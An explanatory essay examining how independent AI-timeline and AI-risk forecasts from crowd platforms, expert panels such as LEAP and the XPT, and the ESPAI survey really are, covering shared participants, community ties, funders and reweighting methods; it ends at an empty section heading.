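# How independent are the platforms, panels and surveys that forecast AI?

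## Which AI forecasts are compared, and what would make them independent?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come from crowd platforms, panels of experts and practised forecasters, and surveys of AI researchers. Crowd platforms, such as Metaculus and Manifold, are websites that combine many users' forecasts. Typical questions are how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and when AI will be able to do most of the work that people do, a threshold known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Readers often compare the answers. When several sources give similar figures, or move in the same direction, whether they corroborate one another depends on how independent the sources are.

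In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared expert surveys, prediction markets and models that project from growth in computing power. They found that the dates for AGI had moved earlier in all of them, and concluded that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal", while adding that every method has serious limitations. Metaculus's median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median in the largest survey of AI researchers went from 2060 to 2047 between its 2022 and 2023 rounds. A well-known model that uses the computing power of the human brain as a benchmark gave a date around 2050 when it came out in 2020, and analysts who feed newer data into models of this kind now get dates around 2030.

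Later in the same report, in a discussion of how forecasts influence the events they predict, Sarma and colleagues write that "forecasting communities and labs also share social networks and incentives", and that this can correlate their errors. This is in tension with their earlier statement, because if the errors are correlated, several sources moving to earlier dates may be closer to one source doing so. The same tension appears in one row of a table, where they rate the movement of AGI dates as a highly robust signal, on a scale meant to cover each signal's "consistency and independence", but also warn that the participant pools are biased. A year before, Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, found the same movement in five groups of forecasters but drew much less from it. None of the forecasts seemed especially reliable to Todd,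 so he thought they neither ruled in nor ruled out AGI arriving soon.

### The platforms, panels and surveys

Anyone can open a Metaculus account and, without staking money, enter a probability or, for a question about a date, a whole distribution. Once the outcome of a question is known, Metaculus scores each user against an impartial baseline and against the other users. Users with good scores get a place on yearly leaderboards and, in tournaments, a share of a cash prize. The headline figure is the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. In an example from the site's help pages, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community prediction of 60%. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones, and excludes bots' forecasts from it by default. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More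 Truth*, the platform's account of its own method, lists the question of when AGI will arrive among the platform's most cited questions.

Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where traders buy shares in an outcome when the price looks too low and sell when it looks too high. Since a share pays a fixed sum if the outcome happens, a price of 30 cents on the dollar implies a probability of 30%. Manifold uses virtual currency, while traders on Polymarket and Kalshi risk real money. The forecast is the current price, not an average of traders' estimates, so people who trade more have more influence on it. Sarma and colleagues give several reasons to be wary of such prices on AGI. A bet on a distant date ties up the trader's money until the question resolves. People with a stake in AI companies may gain from a distorted price, and a market with few traders is easy to distort.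 All crowd platforms also need a condition that someone can check, which is narrower than most people's idea of AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this leads to earlier dates than the surveys give.

Superforecasters are forecasters in a pool run by the company Good Judgment Inc. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s. The company adds others who do very well on its public site, Good Judgment Open. Both contests were about geopolitics, so superforecasters have shown skill at forecasting but may have no particular knowledge of AI.

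Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked about long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants earned rewards for persuasive argument as well as for accuracy. This was unusual, and the organisers did it because they wanted the two groups to try to change each other's minds. The usual summary of the results is a median for each group.

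In June 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey with five or six questions a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first three rounds, with answers from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Experts earn about $167 for each completed survey and superforecasters about $83, and both can win prizes for accuracy as questions resolve. On most numerical questions each panelist gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, and LEAP's headline figure is the median of the middle estimates. Before calculating the median, the researchers reweight the experts so that their ages, employers and other traits match those of the people originally invited, but they don't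 reweight the superforecasters.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) surveys more people and asks less of each. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 round as a rerun of the earlier two with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers given in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Any payment was for taking part and did not depend on accuracy, which Murphy and colleagues contrast with their own panel.

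Turning those answers into one date takes some work. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's three points, giving that person's probability that the milestone arrives by year $t$. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents,

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

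and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, that year was 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging call for judgement. The wording of the question matters more than one would like, too. Half the respondents received fixed years and supplied probabilities, which put the 50% point 34 years away. The other half received fixed probabilities and supplied years, and their 50% point was only 17 years away. The published 2047 is a blend of the two.

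Who chose to answer may also have skewed the results. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of those invited had responded, and that researchers who see little risk from AI may not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about traits they could observe, such as seniority, but much less so about opinions. The survey is also ageing. In July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 round should be out soon, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still treating the October 2023 answers as the latest large survey. Comparing ESPAI's 2047 with a current Metaculus figure means comparing forecasts made in different years, as well as under different definitions.

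### What independence means

For the purpose of corroboration, two sources are independent if, once the truth is fixed, the error of one carries no information about the error of the other. Write $T$ for the true answer, $A$ and $B$ for the two forecasts, and $e_A = A - T$ and $e_B = B - T$ for their errors. The condition is

$$P(e_B \mid e_A, T) = P(e_B \mid T).$$

Learning that $A$ came in ten years too late would then give no reason to expect $B$ to be late as well.

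Suppose two newspapers report that a dam has burst and 40 people are missing. If each paper sent its own reporter, a miscount by one reporter gives us no reason to expect the other to make the same mistake. If both papers ran the same news agency report, any mistake in it appears in both, and a reader who has seen one paper learns almost nothing from the other.

The words "once the truth is fixed" are there because good sources often agree simply by both being right, so agreement alone is no sign of copying. Two forecasters who each call yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will still give the same answer on 68% of questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%.

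Disagreement doesn't show independence either. One newspaper might print the agency's figure of 40 while a more cautious editor at the other cuts it to 30. If the true number is five, both figures are far too high because both came from the agency. ESPAI contains a real example. Grace and colleagues asked some members of the same pool when machines could do every task and others, in the same three weeks, when every occupation would be fully automatable. The answers were 2047 and 2116. Few pairs of AI forecasts have more similar origins, yet these are 69 years apart. They also moved in the same direction between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, by 13 and 48 years. If AI researchers in general are overlooking something about the pace of progress, it will probably push both dates the same way. Groups that have been in contact can also still disagree. In the XPT, after superforecasters and AI experts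 had exchanged arguments for months, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

So the published numbers alone cannot show whether the forecasts are independent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers LEAP's round of April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The groups had also drawn closer on how much AI will matter by 2040. The gap between their average answers on a ten-point scale fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters moved up. Two groups would converge like this if they had read the evidence separately and correctly, but also if they had absorbed the same mistaken view. Their errors would help distinguish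 these explanations, but nobody can measure them yet, because AGI has not arrived and the years the groups named are still two decades away. For now, the available evidence is how the forecasts are produced and how the same sources did on shorter-term questions that have resolved.

This also helps with the phrase "independent methods". The word "independent" may be less deliberate than it looks, because language models drafted most of the RAND report's prose, though human researchers directed and checked it. Sarma and colleagues are partly right, because surveys, markets and computing models each have faults that the others lack. ESPAI's 17-year gap between two wordings cannot affect a price on Polymarket, and a rich trader who distorts that price does not affect ESPAI. When dates move earlier in both, these faults become a less likely explanation. But using different methods does not protect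 against a mistaken belief that survey respondents and traders share. Forecast organisers recognise this problem within their own crowds, and it also arises between crowds. Metaculus explains that individual biases balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way", and Murphy and colleagues note that the wisdom of crowds, in its usual form, assumes independent and unbiased judgments.

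### Three routes to dependence

Sources can come to share errors through the same people, the same communities or the same information.

The most direct way for two forecasts to share errors is for the same person to contribute to both, since that person's mistakes then enter both results. A Metaculus user can also trade on Manifold or accept an invitation to LEAP. The XPT and LEAP both recruit their superforecasters from the Good Judgment pool, and LEAP looks for some of its computer scientists among researchers with top-rated papers at AI conferences, where ESPAI also recruits.

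Two groups with no members in common may still depend on the same influences. Their members may have had the same teachers or employers, read the same few writers and taken the same assumptions for granted. LEAP's organisers thought it worth measuring ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing good by evidence and reasoning in which many people work on or worry about AI risk. This kind of dependence is harder to see than a duplicated name, and removing duplicate participants doesn't reduce it.

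Forecasters with nothing else in common can still share information. They can all extrapolate from the same chart of AI performance, or look up the community prediction before entering their own. This need not make them less accurate, and consulting a good published estimate will often improve on an unaided guess. But it makes their agreement weaker evidence, because information they all took from one source should count only once. The RAND report contains a small example. To support the convergence of dates, Sarma and colleagues cite what they describe as an "independent European policy assessment reviewing the same evidence". That assessment found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, and their reference list names RAND as its publisher.

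## How many of the same people take part in several sources?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people took part in two or more sources. The panels and surveys report how many people answered, and some describe in detail how the organisers found them. The sizes of the samples, and of the pools they were drawn from, put rough limits on the overlap. The pool of superforecasters is small, so the overlap among them is probably large.

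### Superforecasters

According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, the company's professional network has "nearly 200" people. It recruits some of them from Good Judgment Open, a public site with more than 100,000 users.

Several well-known results depend on this small group. The XPT had 89 superforecasters. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues invited 67 through Good Judgment, and 60 took part. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 for *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. A survey of economists and AI experts about AI's economic effects, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, had 38, whom its organisers reached through connections from earlier work.

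The organisers overlap too. Ezra Karger, Zachary Jacobs and Philip Tetlock worked on both LEAP and ForecastBench, and Tetlock co-founded Good Judgment. They also have a good reason to go back to the same superforecasters, who usually agree to take part. Nine in ten of those invited to LEAP did so, compared with about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on its invitation lists.

Suppose that two panels of sizes $a$ and $b$ are separate random draws from a pool of $N$ people. The expected number of people on both is

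$$E = \frac{ab}{N}.$$

If all four panels drew from a fixed pool of $N = 200$ superforecasters, the XPT and LEAP would share about 27, almost half of LEAP's 60. LEAP would share about 12 with ForecastBench and 11 with the economic survey. The four panels had 226 places in total, so at least 26 would have gone to someone who already had one.

These figures are rough because the pool changed between 2022 and 2026, and some people who earned the title may no longer belong to the professional network. If the real pool is twice as large, the expected overlap between the XPT and LEAP falls to about 13. But assuming random draws understates the overlap, since people who agreed to one long forecasting study are more likely to agree to the next. I would be surprised if the XPT and LEAP shared fewer than ten people.

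What follows, then, when two "superforecaster" results agree? We can write the median of panel $j$ as

$$M_j = T + b + s_j,$$

where $T$ is the true answer, $b$ is the error that superforecasters as a group would make, and $s_j$ is the error from which superforecasters happened to be on the panel. When two panels give similar medians, this is evidence that $s_1$ and $s_2$ are small, in other words that neither panel was an odd sample of the pool. It is no evidence about $b$, which is the same in both. A pollster who surveys one town twice can find out whether the first sample was typical of the town, but not whether the town is typical of the country. And if many of the same people are on both panels, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are correlated as well, so the second result is a weaker check even on the sampling.

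LEAP's organisers put a shortened version of the economic survey to their own panel in February 2026. The median superforecaster in both surveys expected annual GDP growth of 2.5% in 2030. The median chance given to rapid AI progress was 10% in the economic survey and 15% in LEAP. We don't know who answered both surveys, so we can't check whether the same people gave a higher number the second time or whether the difference came from those who answered only one. This makes both the agreement on growth and the gap on AI progress hard to interpret.

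The people who hold the participant lists could count repeat participants without much difficulty. Murphy and colleagues mention earlier work that matched respondents in later surveys of AI researchers to their answers in AI Impacts' first survey. The organisers of the economic survey skipped every third name on most of one list of economists because another project using the same list had invited those people. LEAP deliberately included repeat participants in its sample of the public. Most of that sample's members had been especially engaged participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier studies.

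### Forecasters who move between platforms

Samotsvety is a forecasting group that began as a three-person team on INFER (now the RAND Forecasting Initiative), where it took first place in 2020 and 2021. Its *Team achievements* lists 16 members, with profiles that mostly date from 2023. Eight are superforecasters, four have been paid Pro Forecasters on INFER, and twelve report an accuracy score from Good Judgment Open.

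Some individual members connect even more of the sources. Juan Cambeiro was a superforecaster and also an analyst for Metaculus. A member who goes by @belikewater was a superforecaster and an INFER Pro, and also forecast on Metaculus and Manifold. Molly Hickman, one of the three best forecasters in INFER's history at the time, worked as a data analyst at the institute that runs the XPT and LEAP. Hickman and another member, Sam Glover, wrote some of the instructions that Karger and colleagues gave to the AI systems in ForecastBench.

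This matters for AI because people cite Samotsvety's forecasts as a separate source. In 2022 the group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, barring an earlier catastrophe. Four of the eleven members who contributed appear as superforecasters in the 2023 profiles. Someone who treats "Samotsvety" and "the superforecasters" as separate groups may therefore count a few people twice. People are unlikely to think the two agree, though, because the 25% is far above the XPT superforecasters' figures for AI risk.

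The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) also recruits from other platforms. According to *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster*, it reserves a few paid places each season for people who have ranked in the top 50 on a similar site, such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open. Most Pros still qualify through their record on RFI's own site. For its 2023 intake of up to 100 Pros, it also accepted applicants with experience in AI or other specialist subjects.

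Metaculus uses its leaderboards to pick its paid Pro Forecasters, and says it looks at records over several years. Every Pro has forecast on at least 176 questions that have since resolved, and the median Pro on more than 900. Metaculus estimates that all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the site. They earned those records as users of the platform, so the Pros and the Metaculus community overlap. When a Pro team and the community prediction agree, some of the same people may have contributed to both.

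Pros can also have links to the expert panels. Peter Wildeford, one of the Pros Metaculus names, co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that Murphy and colleagues list among the most common employers in LEAP's policy group. "The crowd" and "the experts" are less separate than those labels suggest, though Wildeford's link doesn't show that any Pro is on the LEAP panel.

All these examples come from people with records good enough to advertise, so they are a poor guide to the typical Metaculus or Manifold user, who may well forecast on only one site. The examples do suggest that overlap is greatest among the most accurate forecasters, since a high rank on one platform earns an invitation to another.

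### AI researchers

ESPAI and LEAP are much less likely to share a large part of their respondents. ESPAI's 2,778 answers and its response rate of 15% imply about 18,500 invitations, all to people who had published AI research. LEAP's organisers drew up a much more mixed set of lists:

| Group | Names on LEAP's full lists | Took part |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 |
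| Industry | 1,640 | 57 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 |

These groups reflect how the organisers found each person. After the organisers sorted people by current employer and added those who joined in other ways, the panel of 339 had 76 computer scientists and 76 industry employees.

Most of the names on the computer science list came from rankings of highly cited authors. The direct overlap with ESPAI is in a smaller group, people who were first authors on the best-reviewed papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two conferences that ESPAI also covers. Murphy and colleagues took 40 people from the latest edition of each conference, 20 from the one before, and 10 from each earlier edition back to 2021, for a total of about 170 at most. Around 120 of them came from conferences held after ESPAI had collected its answers, although many had probably published earlier too.

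If every computer scientist and industry employee on the LEAP panel had also answered ESPAI, the overlap would reach its upper limit of 152 people, or 45% of LEAP's experts but only about 5% of ESPAI's respondents. A more realistic assumption is that all 152 were invited to ESPAI and answered at its usual rate of 15%. About 23 people would then be in both, or 7% of LEAP's experts and less than 1% of ESPAI's respondents. The true number could be higher, because some people are more willing to answer surveys than others, or lower, because LEAP's organisers found many industry staff through company records and not all of those people publish.

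LEAP's organisers also let the people they invited recommend others, which added 172 invitees. They asked each respondent for two people they expected largely to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a sensible precaution against a panel of like-minded friends. To stay on the panel, a recommended person had to meet the criteria for one of the other lists or have enough academic citations, and only seven who enrolled did not. Such referrals probably add few people who had also answered ESPAI, and matter more for whether panel members belong to the same circles.

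So the direct overlap between the two expert sources is probably small, although they can still share errors without sharing names.

### Why a head count can mislead

The effect of a shared participant depends on how the source combines individual answers into one number. ESPAI's average gives every respondent equal weight, so 23 people out of 2,778 can hardly affect it. Medians are also fairly robust. Removing $k$ people from a panel moves its median by at most $k/2$ places in the ranking of answers, and it moves that far only if all $k$ were on the same side. If 27 of LEAP's 60 superforecasters had also been in the XPT, removing them could at most move the median to about the 73rd percentile of the original panel. Removing 23 of the 339 experts could move the experts' median only to about the 53rd, ignoring the weights.

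LEAP's weights mean that its experts do not all count equally. Staff of the leading AI companies were 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues' reweighting raises their share to 16%, so each of them counts about twice as much as in an unweighted count.

Each of a panel's forecasts may also come from only some of its members. ForecastBench had 39 superforecasters, but Karger and colleagues gave each of them 20 of the 200 questions and let them answer more. The superforecaster median on a question came from eight people on average, and sometimes from only three. Halfway through the nine-day exercise, they could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

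Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so people who update often have more influence than people who forecast once and leave, although using the median keeps any one person from dominating a question. Active users also forecast on many questions. The site has just over 11,000 resolved questions, so a Pro who has forecast on 900 of them has covered roughly one in twelve. If such people are equally active on AI questions, two Metaculus forecasts about AI may share many contributors, even when thousands of others have used the site.

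Nobody seems to have published what share of the activity on any platform's AI questions comes from its most active users. Rankings are easier to find, but they measure accuracy and don't show who moves the forecast on a question about AGI. Samotsvety's members held all four top places on INFER's overall leaderboard in September 2022. The top places change more often in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found that only two of the humans in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer round.

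A head count is least useful for prediction markets, because influence there depends on money. Suppose 200 people have each bet $20 on an AI question and the price has settled at 30 cents. One trader who thinks the chance is 60%, and has $20,000 to spend, can keep buying until the price is close to 60 cents or nobody is left to sell. The price then mostly reflects one person's opinion, even though 201 people have traded. How long it stays at that level depends on whether anyone with enough money disagrees.

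Some traders have accounts large enough that even one person's presence in several sources could matter. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of a forecasting company used an AI system to turn $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that the founder says it had by then taken nearly all the easy money there. Those profits came from many markets and don't show that anyone dominates the ones about AI. But if a trader of that size also forecast on Metaculus and belonged to a superforecaster panel, the three sources would share only one name out of hundreds, even though that person might have set the market price.

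## Are participants drawn from the same communities?

People who take part in only one source may still belong to the same communities as people in another. The organisers of two panels, the XPT and LEAP, measured participants' ties to one such community, effective altruism (EA). There are plenty of impressions of who uses the crowd platforms, but hardly any data.

### Ties to effective altruism

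In the XPT, about 42% of the experts (roughly 34 of 80) and 9% of the superforecasters (roughly 8 of 89) said they had attended an EA meetup. The organisers looked for experts by contacting academic departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter, then picked the best qualified of several hundred volunteers. This approach tends to find people who already care about existential risk. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on it, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

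Only 32 of the 80 experts were AI specialists, so the share of AI specialists with EA ties could be higher or lower than 42%. Meetup attendance is also a loose measure of those ties, because it includes people who went once out of curiosity and leaves out committed members who live far from any group.

For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues used a much broader definition because they wanted an upper bound on EA affiliation. An expert counted as affiliated if they publicly endorsed EA, described themselves as part of it or close to it, focused their work on AI safety or global catastrophic risks, or had ever had funding ties to EA, either personally or through an employer. An academic with no interest in EA would qualify if an EA funder had once given their employer a grant.

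On this definition, 28% of the experts who responded had EA ties, compared with 14% of those on the original invitation lists. This implies that experts with EA ties were about 2.4 times as likely to end up on the panel as experts without them, though some of that difference may come from people the organisers added later. Neither percentage is comparable with the XPT's 42%, which measures something else.

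The XPT's AI experts gave a chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. EA ties may be part of the explanation, but the two groups also differed in their knowledge of AI and their practice at forecasting. The organisers' later analysis found that participants who were most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. People who mostly discuss AI risk with others who share their concern might well make that mistake, although people in general tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

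### LEAP's reweighting test

People with EA ties were twice as common on the LEAP panel as on the invitation lists, so Murphy and colleagues gave them less weight and checked whether the results changed. This was part of LEAP's usual reweighting of its experts, which uses raking, a standard polling method, to bring the panel close to target shares on several traits at once.

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. For one trait at a time, the method multiplies the weight $w_i$ of each person $i$ by a correction,

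$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \times \frac{\text{target share of } i\text{'s group}}{\text{current weighted share of } i\text{'s group}}.$$

If 28 of 100 respondents have EA ties and the target is 14%, each of the 28 gets a weight of 0.14/0.28 = 0.5, and each of the other 72 gets 0.86/0.72, or about 1.19. The next trait might be employment at a leading AI company. Correcting for that will usually change the EA share a little, because company staff may have more or fewer EA ties than other experts. The method therefore repeats the corrections for all the traits until every share is close to its target.

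The traits were EA ties, employment at a leading AI company, age, gender, continent, education, years of experience and field. Computer science, economics, industry and policy each received a quarter of the total weight. By the end, people with EA ties made up 12% of the weighted panel, slightly less than their share of the invitations.

Murphy and colleagues found no meaningful change in the combined forecasts. For each forecast, they divided the change in the experts' median by the standard deviation of the experts' answers. The typical change was zero in all three rounds they examined. In each round, the middle half of the changes lay between a fall of 0.09 standard deviations and a rise of 0.01, and the largest change on any forecast was a fall of 0.38 standard deviations.

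This is good evidence that LEAP's headline figures in those rounds do not depend on the extra people with EA ties. It is much weaker evidence that those people forecast like everyone else, because a median responds little to a change of this size in the panel's makeup. Suppose that 70% of the experts with EA ties gave answers above the panel's median, compared with 42% of the others. Despite this large difference of opinion, cutting the EA share from 28% to 12% would only move the median from the 50th to around the 46th percentile of the original answers. If many people gave the same round number, the median might not move at all.

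The published comparison also adjusts for all the traits at once. It gives less weight to people with EA ties and doubles the share of staff from the leading AI companies. If both groups expect fast progress, the two adjustments would partly cancel out. Reweighting for EA ties alone would show whether this happened.

As with ESPAI, people's opinions of AI may also affect whether they respond. Raking cannot correct for unrecorded opinions and can make the problem worse. Suppose two economists are the same age, with the same education and no EA ties, but one thinks AI will transform the economy and takes the survey, while the other thinks AI is mostly hype and ignores the invitation. Raking may give the first economist extra weight to make up for missing people like the second, which amplifies the enthusiast's view. None of the recorded traits measures interest in AI, and only about 7% of the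 experts on LEAP's lists took part, so this kind of selection could be substantial.

Raking also does not correct bias in the invitation lists. If the organisers' choice of institutes and conferences favoured one outlook, reweighting to match the lists will reproduce it. The test also came before the Forecasting Research Institute collected LEAP's forecasts of when AGI will arrive, in the eighth round, so it did not cover them.

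### How much recruitment can move the answers

An older survey gives an idea of how much it can matter who is invited. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom put the same questionnaire to four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The groups were attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a conference on AGI and its risks, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

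They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, how likely machines were to greatly surpass people within 30 years after that, and how likely the long-run result was to be an existential catastrophe. The table gives the median for the first two questions and the mean for the third.

| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Far beyond people within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
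|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The two groups' dates are only ten years apart, but the AGI conference group put the probability of catastrophe four times as high as the Greek researchers did. If recruitment still has this effect, a community shared by several sources will affect their forecasts of danger more than their forecasts of dates. LEAP's first three rounds covered general progress, science and adoption, so the reweighting test may have missed the questions where EA ties matter most.

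Differences in turnout affected the combined results. The AGI conference group supplied 42% of the replies, and the combined median date matched that group's median of 2040, although the other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. Weighting the four groups equally would have lowered the combined figure for catastrophe from 18% to 14%.

Some of these differences may come from who chose to reply rather than whom Müller and Bostrom invited. They had organised or hosted the conferences behind the first two groups, so members of those groups knew who was asking, and they replied at much higher rates. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, but only three did,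 too few to say much about the rest. The samples also overlapped slightly, because a reply from someone who belonged to two groups counted in both.

Müller and Bostrom also collected earlier polls, which show an even larger contrast. At a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of AI research, 81% of those who voted thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave even odds that a machine would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain such a gap. People who attend an AGI conference have usually already decided that AGI is worth working on.

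LEAP's groups differ much less. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. Perhaps profession matters less now that everyone has used the same AI products. Or perhaps the people who agree to answer questions about AI every month are similar across professions. The agreement between the four groups would be more informative if the first explanation were true, but the published results fit both.

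### Who uses the crowd platforms?

People often describe the users of Metaculus and Manifold as mostly effective altruists, tech workers or rationalists (a loose community that formed around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI risk). That may be right, but no reliable figure seems to support it for either platform. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the EA Forum, describes Metaculus as "heavily used" by effective altruists and LessWrong readers. Even if that is true, these groups could be a small share of its users.

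Metaculus is in the best position to find out which communities its users come from. A staff member who posts as christian announced the platform's first user survey in nearly three years and promised to share what it learned, but Metaculus does not seem to have published a breakdown of its users' backgrounds. The announcement appeared on an EA website, so responses gathered through it are likely to over-represent users with EA ties. Metaculus did report that users gave $21,966 of their prize winnings to EA-aligned funds and organisations between January 2023 and August 2025. This confirms that some users have ties to EA, but the donations average less than $700 a month and come only from prize winners who chose to donate, so they are very weak evidence about other users.

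For Manifold, the most detailed evidence is a survey that one user ran and wrote up in a series of blog posts. *Survey Results Pt. 4* covers the philosophy questions, which about 150 people answered. One was Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects you to leave the second. Of those who made a choice, 129 would take only the closed box and 13 would take both. Professional philosophers are much more evenly divided, with slightly more in favour of taking both, while LessWrong readers tend to favour taking only the closed box. The Manifold answers look like those of a group with strong rationalist influence, but people who volunteer for a long philosophy questionnaire may not be typical traders.

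The same respondents disagreed widely about AI. One put the chance that everyone dies at 90%, and another thought that no superhuman AI would go rogue in the next 100 years. People who share an intellectual culture can evidently make very different forecasts. In *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, someone who uses both platforms denies that Manifold expresses a collective EA or rationalist view, though this too is one user's impression.

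Among LessWrong users who answered a survey in 2024, 57% considered themselves at least loosely part of EA and 38% at least loosely part of the forecasting community. *ACX Survey Results 2025* has answers from 5,975 readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, and anyone can download about 5,500 of them. Reader surveys like these can show how many readers forecast, but they can't show what share of a platform's forecasters are readers, because that also depends on the platform's size. For example, 2,000 readers would make up two-thirds of a platform with 3,000 active forecasters but only 4% of one with 50,000.

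Overlap among participants is even harder to study in the real-money markets. Pew Research Center analysed trading on Polymarket in May and June 2026 using the platform's activity records, and noted that Kalshi does not make such data available. Trading records show what an account bought and for how much, but not who its owner works for or which blogs they read.

A platform could learn much more by asking its users a few optional questions about their work and communities. It would then need to weight the answers by how much each person contributes to its forecasting questions about AI.

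### Shared funders

Several sources also depend on the same funder. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with long-standing ties to EA that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, has paid for Metaculus, LEAP and ForecastBench, among others. If all 339 LEAP experts answered every survey for a year, their fees alone would come to about $680,000. Few organisations want AI forecasts enough to pay that much, so it isn't surprising that the same funder appears repeatedly. LEAP's definition of EA affiliation includes an employer's funding ties, so the staff of Metaculus and of the institute that runs LEAP would probably count as affiliated.

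A funder can make sources more alike without influencing anyone's forecast, most simply through its choice of topics. A grant-maker that worries about AI catastrophe will be more willing to pay for questions about catastrophe and AGI than about AI in farming. Readers will then find several forecasts about catastrophe and AGI and perhaps none about farming. The number of forecasts on a subject reflects what the funder wanted to know and doesn't mean the evidence is especially strong.

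The people who write the questions also decide what forecasters see before answering. LEAP gives its panelists a historical baseline for each question that has one. When it asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, the baseline was 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Experts, superforecasters and the public were therefore all shown a figure about half the later midpoint. If they reasoned upwards from it, their forecasts may all be too low for the same reason. One decision about a question can thus affect every group that answers it, even when, as here, funding plays no part.

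Grants can affect recruitment just as indirectly. To find policy experts, Murphy and colleagues combined two directories into a list of 62 think tanks and AI initiatives within them, and at first picked up to five research staff at random from each, whatever its size. If a funder helped start ten small AI policy institutes and the directories included them, LEAP's invitation list would grow by as many as 50 people, while spending the same money on expanding one large institute would add nobody. Even if everyone invited gave an honest forecast, the panel would shift towards the views common at small AI policy institutes.

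LEAP's funding also does not seem to have limited it to one view of AI. One of its authors is Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. The panel's median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Polymarket and Kalshi are commercial companies, so their prices could offer a comparison less dependent on the same grants, unless traders are just copying the forecasts those grants paid for.

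## Do forecasters see one another's numbers, and does it change their answers?

Forecasters can easily copy one another because nearly all of these forecasts are public. A Polymarket trader can check Metaculus, and a LEAP panelist can check both before answering. Each source's organisers decide what forecasters see by default, but they can't control what people look up elsewhere.

### What each source shows its forecasters

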